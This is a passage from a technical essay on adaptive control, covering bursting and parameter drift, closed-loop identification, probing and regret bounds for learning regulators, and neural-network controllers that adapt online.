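The strength of the effect depends on how closely the near-end signal resembles itself after the delay. Speech that returns as an echo correlates little with what the speaker is saying by then. A steady tone still correlates strongly with itself, and Andre lists modems, fax machines and touch-tone dialling as sources of tones. On shorter telephone circuits, the round trip is shorter, and even speech may still resemble itself when it returns. This could explain why bursting appeared when telephone companies began to use adaptive cancellers on those circuits.

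Sethares and colleagues analysed simplified models with constant and sinusoidal inputs. A version with one coefficient and constant signals is enough to show what an imbalance of excitation does. Let n be the near-end signal, f the far-end signal and g the fraction that the far hybrid sends back. Let δ be the true echo coefficient minus the filter's estimate, which should be zero. The outgoing residual E and the incoming signal X satisfy

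E = n + δX and X = f + gE.

The filter stops changing when E is zero, which requires δ = −n/f. At that point, it is using the incoming signal to cancel the near-end signal, which is not an echo. Each trip around the loop multiplies a small disturbance by δg. At this value of δ, that factor is −gn/f, so the loop is unstable if gn is larger than f.

Suppose g = 0.5 and f = 1. If n = 1, the factor is −0.5 and disturbances die out. If n = 3, the filter moves towards δ = −3, but the loop becomes unstable before it gets there, at δ = −2. By then the residual has fallen from 3 to 0.5, so cancellation appears to improve until the burst. The ratio n/f plays the same role as the ratio of disturbance to target in Åström's loop.

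Whether the bursts continue depends on this ratio and on the step size. Sethares and Mareels varied both in a simplified model in *Dynamics of an adaptive hybrid* (1991). In some cases the system slowly approached a repeating cycle and the bursts eventually died away. In others it settled into motion that never repeats, and the bursts persisted.

When two people talk at once, the near-end voice may be much louder than the remaining echo. The filter then adjusts mostly in response to that voice. Even if these adjustments average out over time, they disturb coefficients that may have been correct. The usual protection is a double-talk detector, which stops the updates while the near-end speaker is talking. One of Andre's examples detects double talk when the incoming signal is less than 6 dB stronger than the outgoing one (about twice the amplitude).

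Andre considers double-talk detectors insufficient on their own. Reliable ones are hard to build, and even a fairly weak near-end signal can greatly affect the filter. A detector might also mistake the loop's own oscillation for double talk and freeze the filter at the faulty setting, so the oscillation would continue.

The patent's remedy is a second, small adaptive filter that predicts the returning signal from the outgoing residual and subtracts that prediction from the incoming signal. Two coefficients are enough for one tone and four for two tones. The filter cannot predict speech after an unknown delay, so during speech its coefficients go to zero and it has no effect. The filter removes the confounded part of the signal when the correlation is strongest, without adding a probe to the call.

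### How much excitation prevents bursts

A sine wave can supply information in two directions, because it has an amplitude and a phase, while a constant supplies one. A reference signal therefore needs at least n distinct frequencies to determine 2n parameters. A single sine wave is enough for Anderson's process. An echo filter with 32 coefficients would need 16 frequencies, but a dialled digit has only two tones, which leave 28 directions undetermined.

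This count applies to a system without disturbances. With disturbances, the strength of the signal matters too. Narendra and Annaswamy showed in 1986 that all signals stay bounded under the ordinary adaptive law if the level of excitation exceeds a constant times the largest disturbance. This result does not guarantee accurate estimates, and an engineer needs a bound on the disturbance to use it. España and Praly point out that, according to the same work, the estimates can grow without limit if a persistently exciting reference has too little energy.

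Counting frequencies is not enough to predict bursts, as España and Praly's own loop shows. Its target is always constant, but when the target and disturbance are both positive, bursts can occur if their ratio is below a critical value of about 1. España and Praly conjecture that above this value the system reaches its target from any starting point.

### Remedies and their drawbacks

Annaswamy and Fradkov divide the robust methods developed around that time into those that keep the ordinary adaptive law but rely on exciting (sufficiently varied) command signals, and those that modify the law. They compare the modifications to regularisation in machine learning. The table lists the main options.

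| Remedy | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping adaptation | Holds the estimates fixed after tuning or in quiet periods | The controller cannot follow changes, and a bad estimate remains |
| Dead zone | Makes no correction for errors below a threshold | Small errors persist, and the threshold requires a bound on the disturbance |
| Leakage | Pulls the estimates steadily towards a chosen value | The estimates are biased even without disturbances |
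| Projection | Keeps the estimates within a set chosen in advance | Bursts can still occur if the set contains unsafe values |
| Variable forgetting | Retains old data while errors are small | Small changes take longer to register, and large disturbances resemble changes |
| Added probe | Varies the input deliberately | Control is slightly less accurate all the time |

Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, compared several of these in a simulation. The process was ẏ = u + disturbance, and the controller was u = θ₁r + θ₂y, with correct parameters of 1 and −1. For 85 time units, the reference r was a weak sum of two sine waves and the disturbance was −5y, capped at 0.5. The process then behaved like ẏ = u − 5y, for which the best parameters are 1 and 4, and the estimates moved towards those values. For the next 15 time units, the disturbance vanished and the reference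 rose to 1. With θ₂ = 4, the loop became ẏ = r + 4y, which is unstable. The two phases then repeated.

Projection allowed θ₂ to range from −4 to 4, so it did not prevent the bursts, which returned in every cycle. A dead zone of 0.6, just above the disturbance bound, made the bursts much smaller, but the tracking error then reached almost 2 in the undisturbed periods, which is poor for a reference of 1.

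España and Praly's analysis also suggests that a dead zone can leave large errors uncorrected. In their loop, it is certain to keep every trajectory from leaving the stable region only if its threshold is at least the size of the target plus the size of the disturbance. With a threshold that high, the controller ignores even some errors larger than the target. They expect a narrower dead zone to stop the drift in many cases, but it may fail if the engineer does not know an upper limit on the disturbance.

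The most successful method in Tsakalis's simulation used a second estimator to shrink the projection set. This estimator tracks all parameter values consistent with the measurements and a known bound on the disturbance. The initial transient resembled the one with fixed projection, because the early data contained little information about the parameters. After that, the set excluded most of the dangerous region, later bursts were limited, and the tracking error went to zero in the undisturbed periods.

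When Tsakalis started the simulation with the strong reference instead, there was no large initial burst, but the final set of possible parameters was much larger and small errors lasted longer. In this example, the burst had provided much of the information that prevented another one.

The method requires more computation, and it needs a bound on the disturbance that holds at every moment, including during start-up. If the bound is wrong, the constraints can contradict each other and the estimator has to start again. The method's guarantees also apply only to processes whose parameters stay constant.

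Leakage is meant to prevent bursts, but España and Praly cite a finding by Rey, Bitmead and Johnson that adding it can cause bursts in a system that had none. Anderson's example suggests one way this could happen. Leakage towards zero pulls both estimates along the line of perfect predictions towards the origin, where the controller's gain is infinite, and quiet data don't counteract that pull. Leakage towards a good earlier estimate would be safer, but engineers would have to know that the estimate is good and still applies.

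España and Praly look more favourably on stopping adaptation when a drift begins. They suggest a test based on the size of the average parameter correction, which depends on the correlation between the error and the regressor, whereas a dead zone considers only the error. Freezing the estimates may also require some knowledge of the disturbances, and it does not eliminate sustained self-oscillations. But they think it is less likely than leakage or a built-in disturbance model to make matters worse. Those remedies change the direction of the drift, and the new direction could be harmful for some combination of reference signal and model error.

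Adding a probe keeps the data informative but continuously worsens control performance, a loss measured as regret in the next case. Tsakalis suggests that, because the probe has to be strong relative to the disturbance, the best achievable peak error is about as large as the worst disturbance. In 1997, he thought the main difficulty was finding precise rules for the size of the probe that were not too cautious.

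### The dispute over causes

Anderson attributed bursting to references that are not persistently exciting. España and Praly object that their loop can burst even with a persistently exciting reference. Its constant target meets the formal condition because the loop has only one unknown parameter. They attribute repeated bursting to two causes acting together: the drift has no stable resting point within the region of good control, and the algorithm brings the system back by keeping all signals bounded.

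Tsakalis argues that the cause lies in the objective of parameter estimation and does not depend on a particular algorithm. His proof covers any estimator with these properties:

- Given undisturbed data with enough variation, it converges to the parameters that fit the data.
- It changes its estimates at a finite speed.
- It keeps its estimates within a known set that contains the true parameters.

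Let the true parameters be θ* and choose any wrong value θ₀ from the set. Let the regressor φ vary in every direction, but so weakly that φᵀ(θ₀ − θ*) always stays below some tiny limit. Now suppose that the disturbance happens to equal this quantity. The output is

y = φᵀθ* + φᵀ(θ₀ − θ*) = φᵀθ₀.

These data are identical to those from an undisturbed process with parameters θ₀, so the estimator must converge to θ₀. If the regressor then jumps to full strength in the direction of the parameter error, the estimator has no time to respond, and the prediction error is at least about the regressor's full size times the distance between θ₀ and θ*.

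For a single parameter, suppose the estimate must stay between −4 and 4, the true value is −1 and the regressor can reach 1. The worst wrong estimate is 4, which gives a burst of about 5. A disturbance of 0.01 can push the estimate to 4 if the regressor stays at about 0.002 in the quiet phase, and a disturbance of 0.0001 can do the same if the regressor is a hundred times weaker. A smaller disturbance makes the drift slower, but the worst burst stays about the same size.

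This worst-case result assumes the most harmful disturbance and regressor, so it does not show how often real systems burst. The weak regressor is realistic, since good control tends to produce one. A disturbance that imitates a different process is a stronger assumption, but omitted dynamics and feedback through the outside world can make the disturbance depend on the system's own signals, as in the echo canceller.

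The two explanations overlap. The regressor in Tsakalis's quiet phase also satisfies the formal definition of persistent excitation, but it is weak compared with the disturbance. España and Praly's target below the critical ratio is weak in the same sense, and Narendra and Annaswamy's guarantee holds only if this kind of ratio meets a minimum. Lack of excitation therefore explains much of the evidence if excitation is measured relative to the disturbance. España and Praly's analysis also explains why the bursts recur. Tsakalis's proof provides a test for remedies, because a method can escape his bound only by violating one of its assumptions. A dead zone drops the requirement that the estimates converge exactly, and switching rapidly among several estimators removes the limit on speed.

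Bursts can also occur without any disturbance if the process changes. Tsakalis considers a regressor that falls to zero while the true parameters slowly move across the allowed set. In the example above, the parameter could move from −4 to 4 and produce an error of 8 when the regressor returns. A dead zone does not protect against this, because there is no error to measure until the burst.

Åström describes another mechanism, in which the adaptation rule feeds sensor noise into the controller's parameters and makes the strength of the feedback fluctuate. The simplest model is a variable that decays at an average rate of 1, with random fluctuations in that rate and a separate random push on the variable itself. If the fluctuations in the rate have an intensity above 2, the variable's variance is infinite. At an intensity of 1, with the two noise sources independent, the formula for the distribution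 puts the variable more than five standard deviations from zero about 0.3% of the time, compared with less than one in a million for a normal distribution. If the two noise sources are strongly correlated, the bursts are asymmetric. This mechanism does not need a slow drift, so looking for drift would not reveal it in advance.

### Warning signs in the logs

Prediction errors give poor warning of bursts that follow drift. In *Parameter drift in LMS adaptive filters* (1986), Sethares, Lawrence and colleagues studied LMS, a gradient rule often used in echo cancellers. They found that when excitation is inadequate, the parameter estimates can slowly go to infinity while the inputs, outputs and prediction errors stay bounded. The errors may even decay to zero.

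The estimates are more informative. If they keep moving in one direction while errors are small, they are probably drifting, especially if several of them move in a fixed ratio, as b̂ and ĉ do in Anderson's example. In a least-squares estimator with forgetting, a steadily growing gain can be a warning sign before the estimates move. Engineers can also sum φφᵀ over a recent window and compare the smallest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix with the level of the disturbances. A low value means there is a direction in which the estimates could drift unnoticed.

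Small disturbances directly test the model. In Anderson's loop with d = 2, a deviation should shrink at a rate of 2. If the logged rate is 1, b̂ is twice the true b, even though the controller holds its target perfectly between disturbances. In Åström's loop, the warning sign is a deviation that alternates above and below the target and takes longer to die out after each disturbance. For an echo canceller, one check based on Andre's account is whether the incoming signal is correlated with the outgoing residual while the near-end line carries a tone.

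If the process changes in a direction without excitation, the errors and estimates may both stay the same. Tsakalis calls the estimator "blind" to such changes. A log can still record how long ago each direction last had enough excitation for a reliable estimate. The longer the gap, the more the controller depends on the assumption that the process has not changed since.

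## A regulator that adds noise to its own commands

Bursts tend to follow quiet periods, so constant background noise might seem to make a process easier to learn. Under a fixed feedback rule, however, noise can keep every signal moving and still leave a learner unable to tell what its own actions do. Take a regulator that tries to hold a quantity x at zero:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + noise, with u(t) = −k·x(t).

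Here a is the carry-over from one step to the next, b is the effect of the action u, and k is the regulator's gain, or strength of response. Substituting the rule into the process gives

x(t+1) = (a − bk)·x(t) + noise.

The log determines only a − bk, however long it is. With a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and k = 0.8, that value is 0.5. A model with a = 0.5 and b = 0, in which the actions do nothing, therefore fits the log as well as the true values do, and so does a model with a = 1.3 and b = 1. If the noise has a variance of 1, the variance is 1.33 for x and 0.85 for u. Both signals vary substantially, but every pair (x, u) lies on the same straight line.

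Such logs are common. According to Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), closed-loop data mostly come from normal operation with a controller running, as in production plants, heating systems and water supply.

The false model does harm once someone acts on it. An engineer who believed that the actions do nothing would switch the regulator off, and the variance of x would rise from 1.33 to 5.26. If the learner kept its old data, it could then work out the true effect of its actions, because the old data give a − 0.8b = 0.5 and the new data give a = 0.9, so b = 0.5. A learner that discounts old data might conclude instead that a has risen to 0.9 and that its actions still do nothing. It would then keep u at zero and never collect the data needed to correct the mistake.

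### Estimates that confirm themselves

Many adaptive controllers follow certainty equivalence, acting as if their current estimates were correct, much as a greedy policy does. Suppose the cost at each step is x² + u², which penalizes both deviations and effort. This is the simplest case of the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard test problem with a linear process and quadratic costs. With the true a and b, the best gain is 0.62 and the average cost is 2.12.

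A learner that estimates a = 0.80 and b = 0.16 calculates a best gain of 0.30 and predicts a carry-over of 0.75 under that gain. The real carry-over is 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.30, which is also 0.75. Because the prediction is right, the learner doesn't correct its estimates, even though the cost is 2.49, which is 17% above the minimum. Infinitely many pairs of estimates lead to a gain under which their prediction is correct. These pairs form a curve that ends at the belief that the actions do nothing, where the cost is 5.26.

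Estimates can converge to a false value even when noise is present. *Adaptive control with the stochastic approximation algorithm* (Becker, Kumar and Wei, 1985) studies a gradient-like update rule in minimum variance control, where the only aim is to keep the output's variance low. It proves that if no simpler controller achieves the minimum variance, the estimates converge to a random multiple of the true parameters. This limit is false with positive probability, and in some cases with probability one.

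Under that aim, multiplying both estimates by the same factor does no harm. The best gain for the example regulator is a/b, so estimates of 1.8 and 1.0 give the same gain as the true 0.9 and 0.5. But if the engineer later decided to limit effort too, by minimizing x² + u², the doubled estimates would lead to a gain of 1.40 instead of 0.62, and x² + u² would be 45% above its minimum.

Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, found a related trap in a problem with one unknown sensitivity. With positive probability, the estimates converge to a value at which the decisions yield no information, and that value can be wrong. A later case on pricing discusses this further.

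### Conditions for identification in closed loop

In the 1970s engineers were unsure when they could identify a process from closed-loop data, because some common methods fail on such data. Correlation-based methods, which do not assume that an action precedes its effect, can return the inverse of the controller. For the example regulator they would give x = −1.25u, which describes only the regulator.

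Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, cleared up much of the confusion. They assume a linear process, a delay somewhere in the loop, a set of models that includes the truth, and a method that fits models by their prediction errors, such as least squares. A loop can then hide the process only if the action is an exact linear function of the measurements and the rule never changes. Their conditions suggest several ways out:

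- **An extra input.** A persistently exciting signal added to every input makes the process identifiable whatever the feedback rule.
- **Switching between rules.** If there are as many inputs as outputs, two sufficiently different rules are enough. For a single gain, Pelckmans (2010) writes this as two equations that have a unique solution only if the gains differ. In the example, a gain of 0.8 gives a carry-over of 0.5 and a gain of 0.6 gives 0.6, so b = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.
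- **A more complex rule.** If u(t) = −k₁x(t) − k₂x(t−1), the data determine a − bk₁ and bk₂. Since the engineer knows k₂, b follows.

The more complex rule works only if the process does not depend on x(t−1). If it might depend on it through an unknown coefficient a₂, the data determine only a − bk₁ and a₂ − bk₂, which gives two equations for three unknowns (a, a₂ and b). Gustavsson and colleagues warn that data from the same experiment cannot test this assumption, so the engineer has to know the order of the process in advance.

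With a simple fixed rule, knowing the gain k exactly does not help separate a from b, because both are still unknown in a − bk. If a is also known, b is the only unknown left.

### The recorded probe as an instrument

The example regulator reacts only to x, which is in the log. A controller that also reacts to something outside the log creates a confounder, and then variation alone is not enough. Let the outcome be

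y = 0.5u − w, with u = w + e,

where w is a load with a variance of 1 that an operator sees and responds to but does not record, and e is a probe. Without the probe, y = −0.5w and u = w, so a regression of y on u gives −0.5. The action looks harmful, as heating did with the weaker thermostat. If the operator stopped acting, the mean squared outcome would rise from 0.25 to 1.

A probe with a variance of 0.01 barely changes the regression, which now gives 0.5 − 1/1.01, or −0.49. Using the recorded probe as an instrument gives the right answer:

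cov(y, e) / cov(u, e) = 0.005 / 0.01 = 0.5.

The load averages out, as the weather did in the thermostat's coin-toss comparison, as long as the probe affects the outcome only through the action. If the operator noticed the probe and offset half of it, both covariances would halve and their ratio would stay the same, but estimating it equally precisely would take four times as many samples.

The sampling error of the ratio comes from chance correlation between load and probe. Over n steps, the sum of w·e has a standard deviation of 0.1√n, while the sum of u·e is about 0.01n. The standard error is therefore about 10/√n, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 10,000 samples. With 100 samples, the random error in the denominator is as large as its expected value, so the ratio could take almost any value.

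The probe adds 0.0025 per step to the mean squared outcome of 0.25, an increase of 1%, which comes to 25 over 10,000 steps. A probe twice as strong would add four times as much per step but need a quarter of the time. For a given precision, the size of the probe therefore changes how long the learning takes but not the total it adds. The probe is worthwhile here. With an effect of 0.5, the operator should respond with u = 2w, which would cancel the load completely. Even with the remaining error of 0.1 in the estimate, the improvement offsets the 25 within about 120 steps.

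The same arithmetic applies to the example regulator without a confounder. If it adds a probe with a variance of 0.01 to its action, ordinary least squares estimates b with a standard error of 10/√n. The combination a − bk, which can be estimated without a probe, has a standard error of 0.87/√n. After 10,000 steps, the standard error is about 0.1 for b and about 0.009 for the combination.

### Caution and probing

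A controller that is unsure of b has a good reason to act gently, and this makes learning harder. Suppose it knows that a = 0.9 and estimates b at 0.5 with a variance of V. The expected square of the next state, apart from the noise, is

(0.9x + 0.5u)² + V·u².

The gain that minimises this is 0.45/(0.25 + V), which is 1.8 if b is known exactly and 0.9 if V is 0.25. The information each step provides about b is proportional to u², so for a given x, halving the gain cuts that information to about a quarter. If b is very uncertain, the controller therefore hardly acts and learns little, so b stays uncertain.

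Feldbaum's dual control accounts for how an action affects what the controller learns, so its action may be stronger than caution alone would recommend. Computing the ideal mixture of caution and probing requires planning for everything the controller might learn, which is practical only for very small problems. Adding a random probe to a certainty-equivalent action is a crude substitute. Annaswamy and Fradkov recount that researchers in the 1990s developed a theory of optimal adaptive control in which this probing diminishes over time. Regret theory later settled how fast it should diminish.

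### Why the probe variance should shrink as 1/√t

The regret is the sum of two losses. A probe with variance s² adds a loss proportional to s² at each step. An error in the estimate of b adds a loss proportional to the square of the error, because the loss curve is flat at the best gain and rises on both sides.

The variance of the estimate of b after t steps is inversely proportional to the sum of the probe variances so far. If the probe variance at step t is c/√t, that sum is about 2c√t, and the squared error in b is about 1/(2c√t) for noise with a variance of 1. Both losses per step are then proportional to 1/√t. The sum of 1/√t over T steps is about 2√T, so the regret is of order √T.

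Among powers of t, shrinking the probe variance as 1/√t makes regret grow most slowly. If the variance shrinks as 1/t^p, with p between 0 and 1, the total regret from probing grows as T^(1−p) and the total regret from errors as T^p. The larger exponent is smallest when p = 1/2. With a constant probe (p = 0), regret is proportional to T. With p = 3/4, the probe fades too fast, and the regret from errors grows as T^(3/4).

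For the example regulator with the cost x² + u², the best constant is c ≈ 0.71, and the two losses add up to about 4.4√T. Over a million steps, that is roughly 4,400, or 0.2% of the total running cost of 2.1 million. Over 10,000 steps, it is 2%. This calculation ignores the early stage, when the estimates are too poor for the approximations to hold.

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that the rate is right for the general problem. They assume that the learner observes the full state, that the noise is Gaussian, that the costs are known and quadratic with a cost on every action, and that the learner starts with a controller that stabilises the process. The process may have many states and inputs, all with unknown coefficients. Their algorithm updates its estimates at intervals that double in length, and the variance of its probe is inversely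 proportional to the square root of the interval's length. With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, its regret is of order

√(dᵤ²·dₓ·T),

where dᵤ is the number of inputs and dₓ the number of states.

They also proved a matching lower bound. For any sufficiently non-degenerate process and any algorithm, there is a nearby process on which the algorithm's regret is at least of this order. For the example regulator, the nearby processes have an effect of b + Δ and a carry-over of a + kΔ, where k is the best gain for the original process. These processes all produce the same data under gain k, but each has a different best gain, so a learner must deviate from k to do well on all of them.

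This result disproved a conjecture that regret could be kept to logarithmic growth, as it can in many simpler problems whose costs have the same curvature. It also means that, apart from logarithmic factors, sophisticated exploration cannot make regret grow more slowly with time or the size of the process than simple random noise does.

### Optimal control that yields no information

The lower bound does not settle what happens when an engineer already knows part of the process. Ziemann and Sandberg (2021), in *On Uninformative Optimal Policies in Adaptive LQR with Unknown B-Matrix*, showed that such knowledge does not always help. They call an optimal policy uninformative if the parameters could change in some direction that would make a different controller optimal without affecting the data produced under the original one.

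In a simple example, a regulator has a known carry-over of 0.9 and its action has no effect. The best gain is zero, so the optimal regulator never acts. Its log is therefore the same as it would be if the action's effect, b, were slightly positive or negative, and in either case acting would help.

*Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (Ziemann and Sandberg, 2022) gives a bound that shows why this makes regret of order √T unavoidable. Let I be the Fisher information in the hidden direction, which limits how precisely any method can estimate the parameter. Running the optimal controller gives I = 0, so a learner can gain information only by deviating from it. Regret measures these deviations, so I is at most a constant times the regret R. The squared error at each of the T steps is at least of order 1/I, and therefore at least of order 1/R. Over all T steps,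 this makes R at least of order T/R, so R is at least of order √T.

The theorem assumes a linear process that has Gaussian noise and that some controller can stabilise, with known costs on both states and actions. Ziemann and Sandberg show that almost every process with a fully observed state and entirely unknown coefficients meets the condition for uninformativeness. They also extend the √T bound to some processes whose state the controller only partly observes.

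They had asked whether logarithmic regret is always possible when this obstacle is absent. Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, answered yes for processes within a distance proportional to T^(−1/4) of a known model. Regret grows as log T if every small change in the process that is undetectable while the optimal controller is running also leaves the optimal controller unchanged, and as √T otherwise. If small changes in the unknown parameters do not affect the best gain, regret stays bounded.

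Liu gives examples of both kinds of invisible change. In the harmful one, a quantity has a carry-over of 0.6 + 0.3s, and the action's effect on it is 1 + s. With a gain of 0.3, the carry-over under control is 0.3 for every s, but the best gain changes by about 0.15 per unit of s. In the harmless one, the action affects a second quantity that has no memory, in a way that the existing rule happens to cancel. The best rule stays the same even though the process depends on s.

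This kind of ignorance is rarely harmless. If the state matrix is invertible and every action has a cost, Liu's condition requires the learner to be able to identify the whole process under optimal control. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, show that the requirement is weaker when some actions have no cost. In the example regulator with the cost x², only the ratio a/b matters, and the loop's behavior determines that ratio.

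For a regulator with one state and one input, a true carry-over other than zero and a true effect other than zero unless the table gives it as zero, the results are:

| Unknown | Cost per step | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| a | x² + u² | log T |
| b | x² + u² | log T |
| b, whose true value is zero | x² + u² | √T |
| a and b | x² + u² | √T |
| a and b | x² | at most log² T |

After a million steps, ignoring constants, log T is about 14, log² T is about 190 and √T is 1,000. A single run would hardly show the difference because, as Vignola and colleagues point out, the total cost fluctuates by order √T even under the optimal controller. The logarithmic rates are therefore meaningful only as averages over many runs.

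### Safer and cheaper ways to probe

Engineers may object that random noise has no place in a chemical reactor or an aircraft, and it is sometimes wasteful when the existing controller works well. Liu shows that if the true process is within a distance r of a known model, using that model's controller without any learning gives regret of at most order 1 + T·r² over T steps. When r is below about T^(−1/4), this is no worse than √T, and probing cannot improve the rate in the difficult cases. This threshold falls as the run gets longer, so smaller uncertainties justify probing. Ignoring constants, it is 0.1 for 10,000 steps and 0.03 for a million.

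When learning is worthwhile, the regulator can get the variation it needs without injecting noise. Gustavsson and colleagues also analyze changes of set point, which many plants make anyway. The table compares several sources of variation for the example regulator, assuming noise with a variance of 1 and a target standard error of 0.1 for b.

| Source of variation | Samples needed | Variance of x | Variance of u |
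|---|---|---|---|
| None, gain 0.8 | No number suffices | 1.33 | 0.85 |
| Probe with variance 0.01, gain 0.8 | 10,000 | 1.34 | 0.87 |
| Alternating between gains of 0.8 and 0.6 | About 7,000 | 1.45 | 0.71 |
| Random set point of 0.5 or −0.5, gain 0.8 | About 625 | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| Probe with variance 1.33, gain 1.8 | 75 | 1.33 | 5.65 |

Set-point changes cause little extra disruption when users want them anyway, but they are a valid instrument only if they are unrelated to the disturbances. If an operator lowers the set point whenever a heavy load is coming and doesn't record the load, the confounding returns.

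The last row follows a rule of thumb from Gustavsson and colleagues, which is to reduce the output's variance as far as feedback allows and then add a probe until the variance reaches its permitted limit. For a first-order process with a limit on output variance, they found that this is the most informative experiment, and that an experiment without feedback is generally worse. In the example, x varies no more than under the original regulator, but learning takes 75 samples instead of 10,000. However, the actions are much larger, and an actuator may not tolerate them. The method also requires the minimum-variance gain, a/b, before the process is known. Gustavsson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting a self-tuning regulator find the gain first.

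Vignola and colleagues propose an algorithm that adds noise only at the start. It begins with a gain known to keep the system stable and adds random noise for a number of steps proportional to log T. It then follows certainty equivalence without added noise, updating its estimates as it goes. If the estimated model has no stabilising controller, or if the new gain or the state exceeds a preset threshold, the algorithm returns permanently to the original gain. When the data generated by optimal control are enough to identify the optimal controller, the expected regret is at most of order log² T.

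These checks keep rare failures from dominating the average cost. The state can still cross a physical limit, because Gaussian noise has no upper bound and the check on the state acts only after the threshold has been passed. The algorithm also needs the stable starting gain and rough bounds on the process. For a new machine, finding that gain may be the dangerous part. These linear guarantees also do not cover controllers built from neural networks.

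The controller can also scale its probe with its uncertainty. The 2026 method described earlier does this by tying the probe's size to the covariance from recursive least squares. With a forgetting factor, estimator wind-up would bring the probe back when the controller's knowledge is out of date. The regret bounds above assume that the process never changes. If it keeps changing at a steady rate in a direction that can't be observed during normal operation, the controller can never phase out the probe, and regret grows in proportion to time.

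## Neural networks that keep adapting while they control a machine

With enough variation in its signals, a learner can determine every parameter of a linear regulator. This is not true of most neural networks, because different weights (the network's adjustable parameters) can give exactly the same output. Hart, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation*, give a very small example, a network with one input x and two weights:

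output = w₁·w₀·x.

Doubling w₁ and halving w₀ leaves the output unchanged for every x. If the true relation is y = x, the (w₁, w₀) pairs (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) all fit it exactly.

### Why no input excites every weight

In a linear model, the regressor φ shows how strongly each parameter affects the prediction. In a network, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights takes the place of φ. For the pair (w₁, w₀), the gradient is (w₀x, w₁x). If the weights are fixed, it lies along the same line for every input x, so the matrix that sums φφᵀ over a window always has an eigenvalue of zero. No input excites the direction in which one weight grows while the other shrinks in proportion.

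Larger networks can also have too little data to determine their weights. Each observation of a single output constrains the weights in at most one direction, so 1,000 observations leave at least 9,000 directions undetermined in a network with 10,000 weights. More varied data can reduce that number, but the weights can still be rescaled without changing the output.

Rescaling doesn't change the network's predictions, but it affects further learning. Near a perfect fit, a gradient step of size γ multiplies the prediction error by about 1 − γ(w₀² + w₁²)x². With x = 1 and γ = 0.05, this factor is 0.9 for the pair (1, 1) and −4 for (10, 0.1), which makes the same predictions. A small error therefore dies out in the first network but quadruples in size at every step in the second.

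Drift is a well-understood risk in neural controllers whose output is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the state, because the equations of adaptive control apply to them directly. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) explains that the small mismatch remaining between any finite network and the real machine can make the weights of these controllers drift indefinitely. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (2022) warns that the weights may become very large and turn the controller into a high-gain one, the same dangerous condition as in Anderson's example of bursting.

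Drift does not always do visible harm. *Predicting non-linear dynamics by stable local learning* (2017) identifies the same cause of drift in a simulated network of spiking neurons. But the prediction error kept falling for longer than the usual learning time, so the simulations used neither leakage nor a dead zone.

### What the network needs to identify

*Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (Patil, 2026) describes the result of learning as a set of parameters that fit the data equally well. Regularisation, such as a steady pull towards zero, selects one member of this set without adding information about the machine, while excitation makes the set smaller.

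For most purposes, it doesn't matter which weights the learner selects, as long as all the candidates give the same function where the machine will operate. A robot that repeats one movement needs accurate outputs only for the states in that movement. But if engineers use the model to detect faults or to predict the state when a sensor drops out, two uses that Hart and colleagues mention, the function has to be right in states that normal operation rarely reaches.

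A controller that uses the model to choose new actions also needs it to predict their effects. Under a fixed feedback rule u = g(x), all the data lie on a curve, and a flexible network can fit them with any surface that passes through that curve. These surfaces may give completely different predictions for what happens if the controller changes u while x stays the same. The linear regulator in the previous section had the same problem, but its data fixed the combination a − bk for all states. To learn the effect of an action, a network needs data in which the action varies independently of the state, across the range of states where the controller will use it.

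### A joint whose stiffness stayed hidden

In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) distinguishes three errors that arise when a trained network joins a control loop. The closed-loop identification error is bias from training data in which the controller was already reacting to disturbances. The action error arises when the network's own actions move the machine into states its training data did not cover. The tracking error is the gap between the current weights and the best ones, which change as the machine's state changes. In the experiment, Lippi measures the tracking error as the mean squared distance between the machine's state and its reference.

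The experiment simulates a Duffing oscillator, a standard model of a spring with nonlinear stiffness, as a stand-in for an exoskeleton joint:

x(k+1) = 1.05·x(k) + 0.15·x(k)³ + u(k) + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.025. For 150 steps, a conventional controller made the joint follow a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.3. A network with eight hidden neurons then learned from the remaining errors. Lippi froze its weights and gave the joint a much larger movement to follow, with the conventional controller still running alongside the network. In a final phase, the network updated its weights after every sample, with a cap on the size of the gradient.

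The calibration data contained almost no information about the cubic term. At x = 0.3 this term is only 0.004, about a sixth of the noise. Suppose the joint followed the sine wave exactly and a learner estimated only the two coefficients, 1.05 and 0.15, by least squares. After 150 steps, the standard error of the cubic coefficient would be about 0.43, nearly three times its true value. A calibration movement three times as large would reduce the standard error to 0.016.

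That larger movement would be a useful probe, but engineers would have to choose its size without knowing the stiffness. If we ignore its response to the rate of change, the conventional controller can return the joint to zero only from positions below about 1.9, because the cubic term is too strong beyond that. An amplitude of 0.9 is safe in this model, but engineers could not have known that from the calibration data. A neural network also needs data from the whole range, because it has no built-in assumption that the missing term is cubic.

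Lippi ran the simulation 100 times. The frozen network diverged in 64 runs, and the table gives averages for the other 36.

| Controller | Mean squared tracking error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.204 |
| With the frozen network | 0.122 |
| With online learning and a gradient cap | 0.0044 |
| With online learning at a low rate (0.01) | 0.710 |
| With online learning at a high rate (0.5) and no cap | 19.3 |

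The frozen network therefore appears to outperform the conventional controller in a comparison that excludes the network's worst failures. The result for slow learning is also uncertain, because its variance of 14 suggests that a few very bad runs raised the average.

Lippi tested a method designed to remove the identification bias during calibration, but the frozen model still had a tracking error of 0.212 and distorted the amplitude of the movement by 48%. Confounding was therefore not the main problem. A classical adaptive controller, linear in its parameters, had an error of 0.0062, close to that of the adapting network. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from continued adaptation rather than from the network's flexibility.

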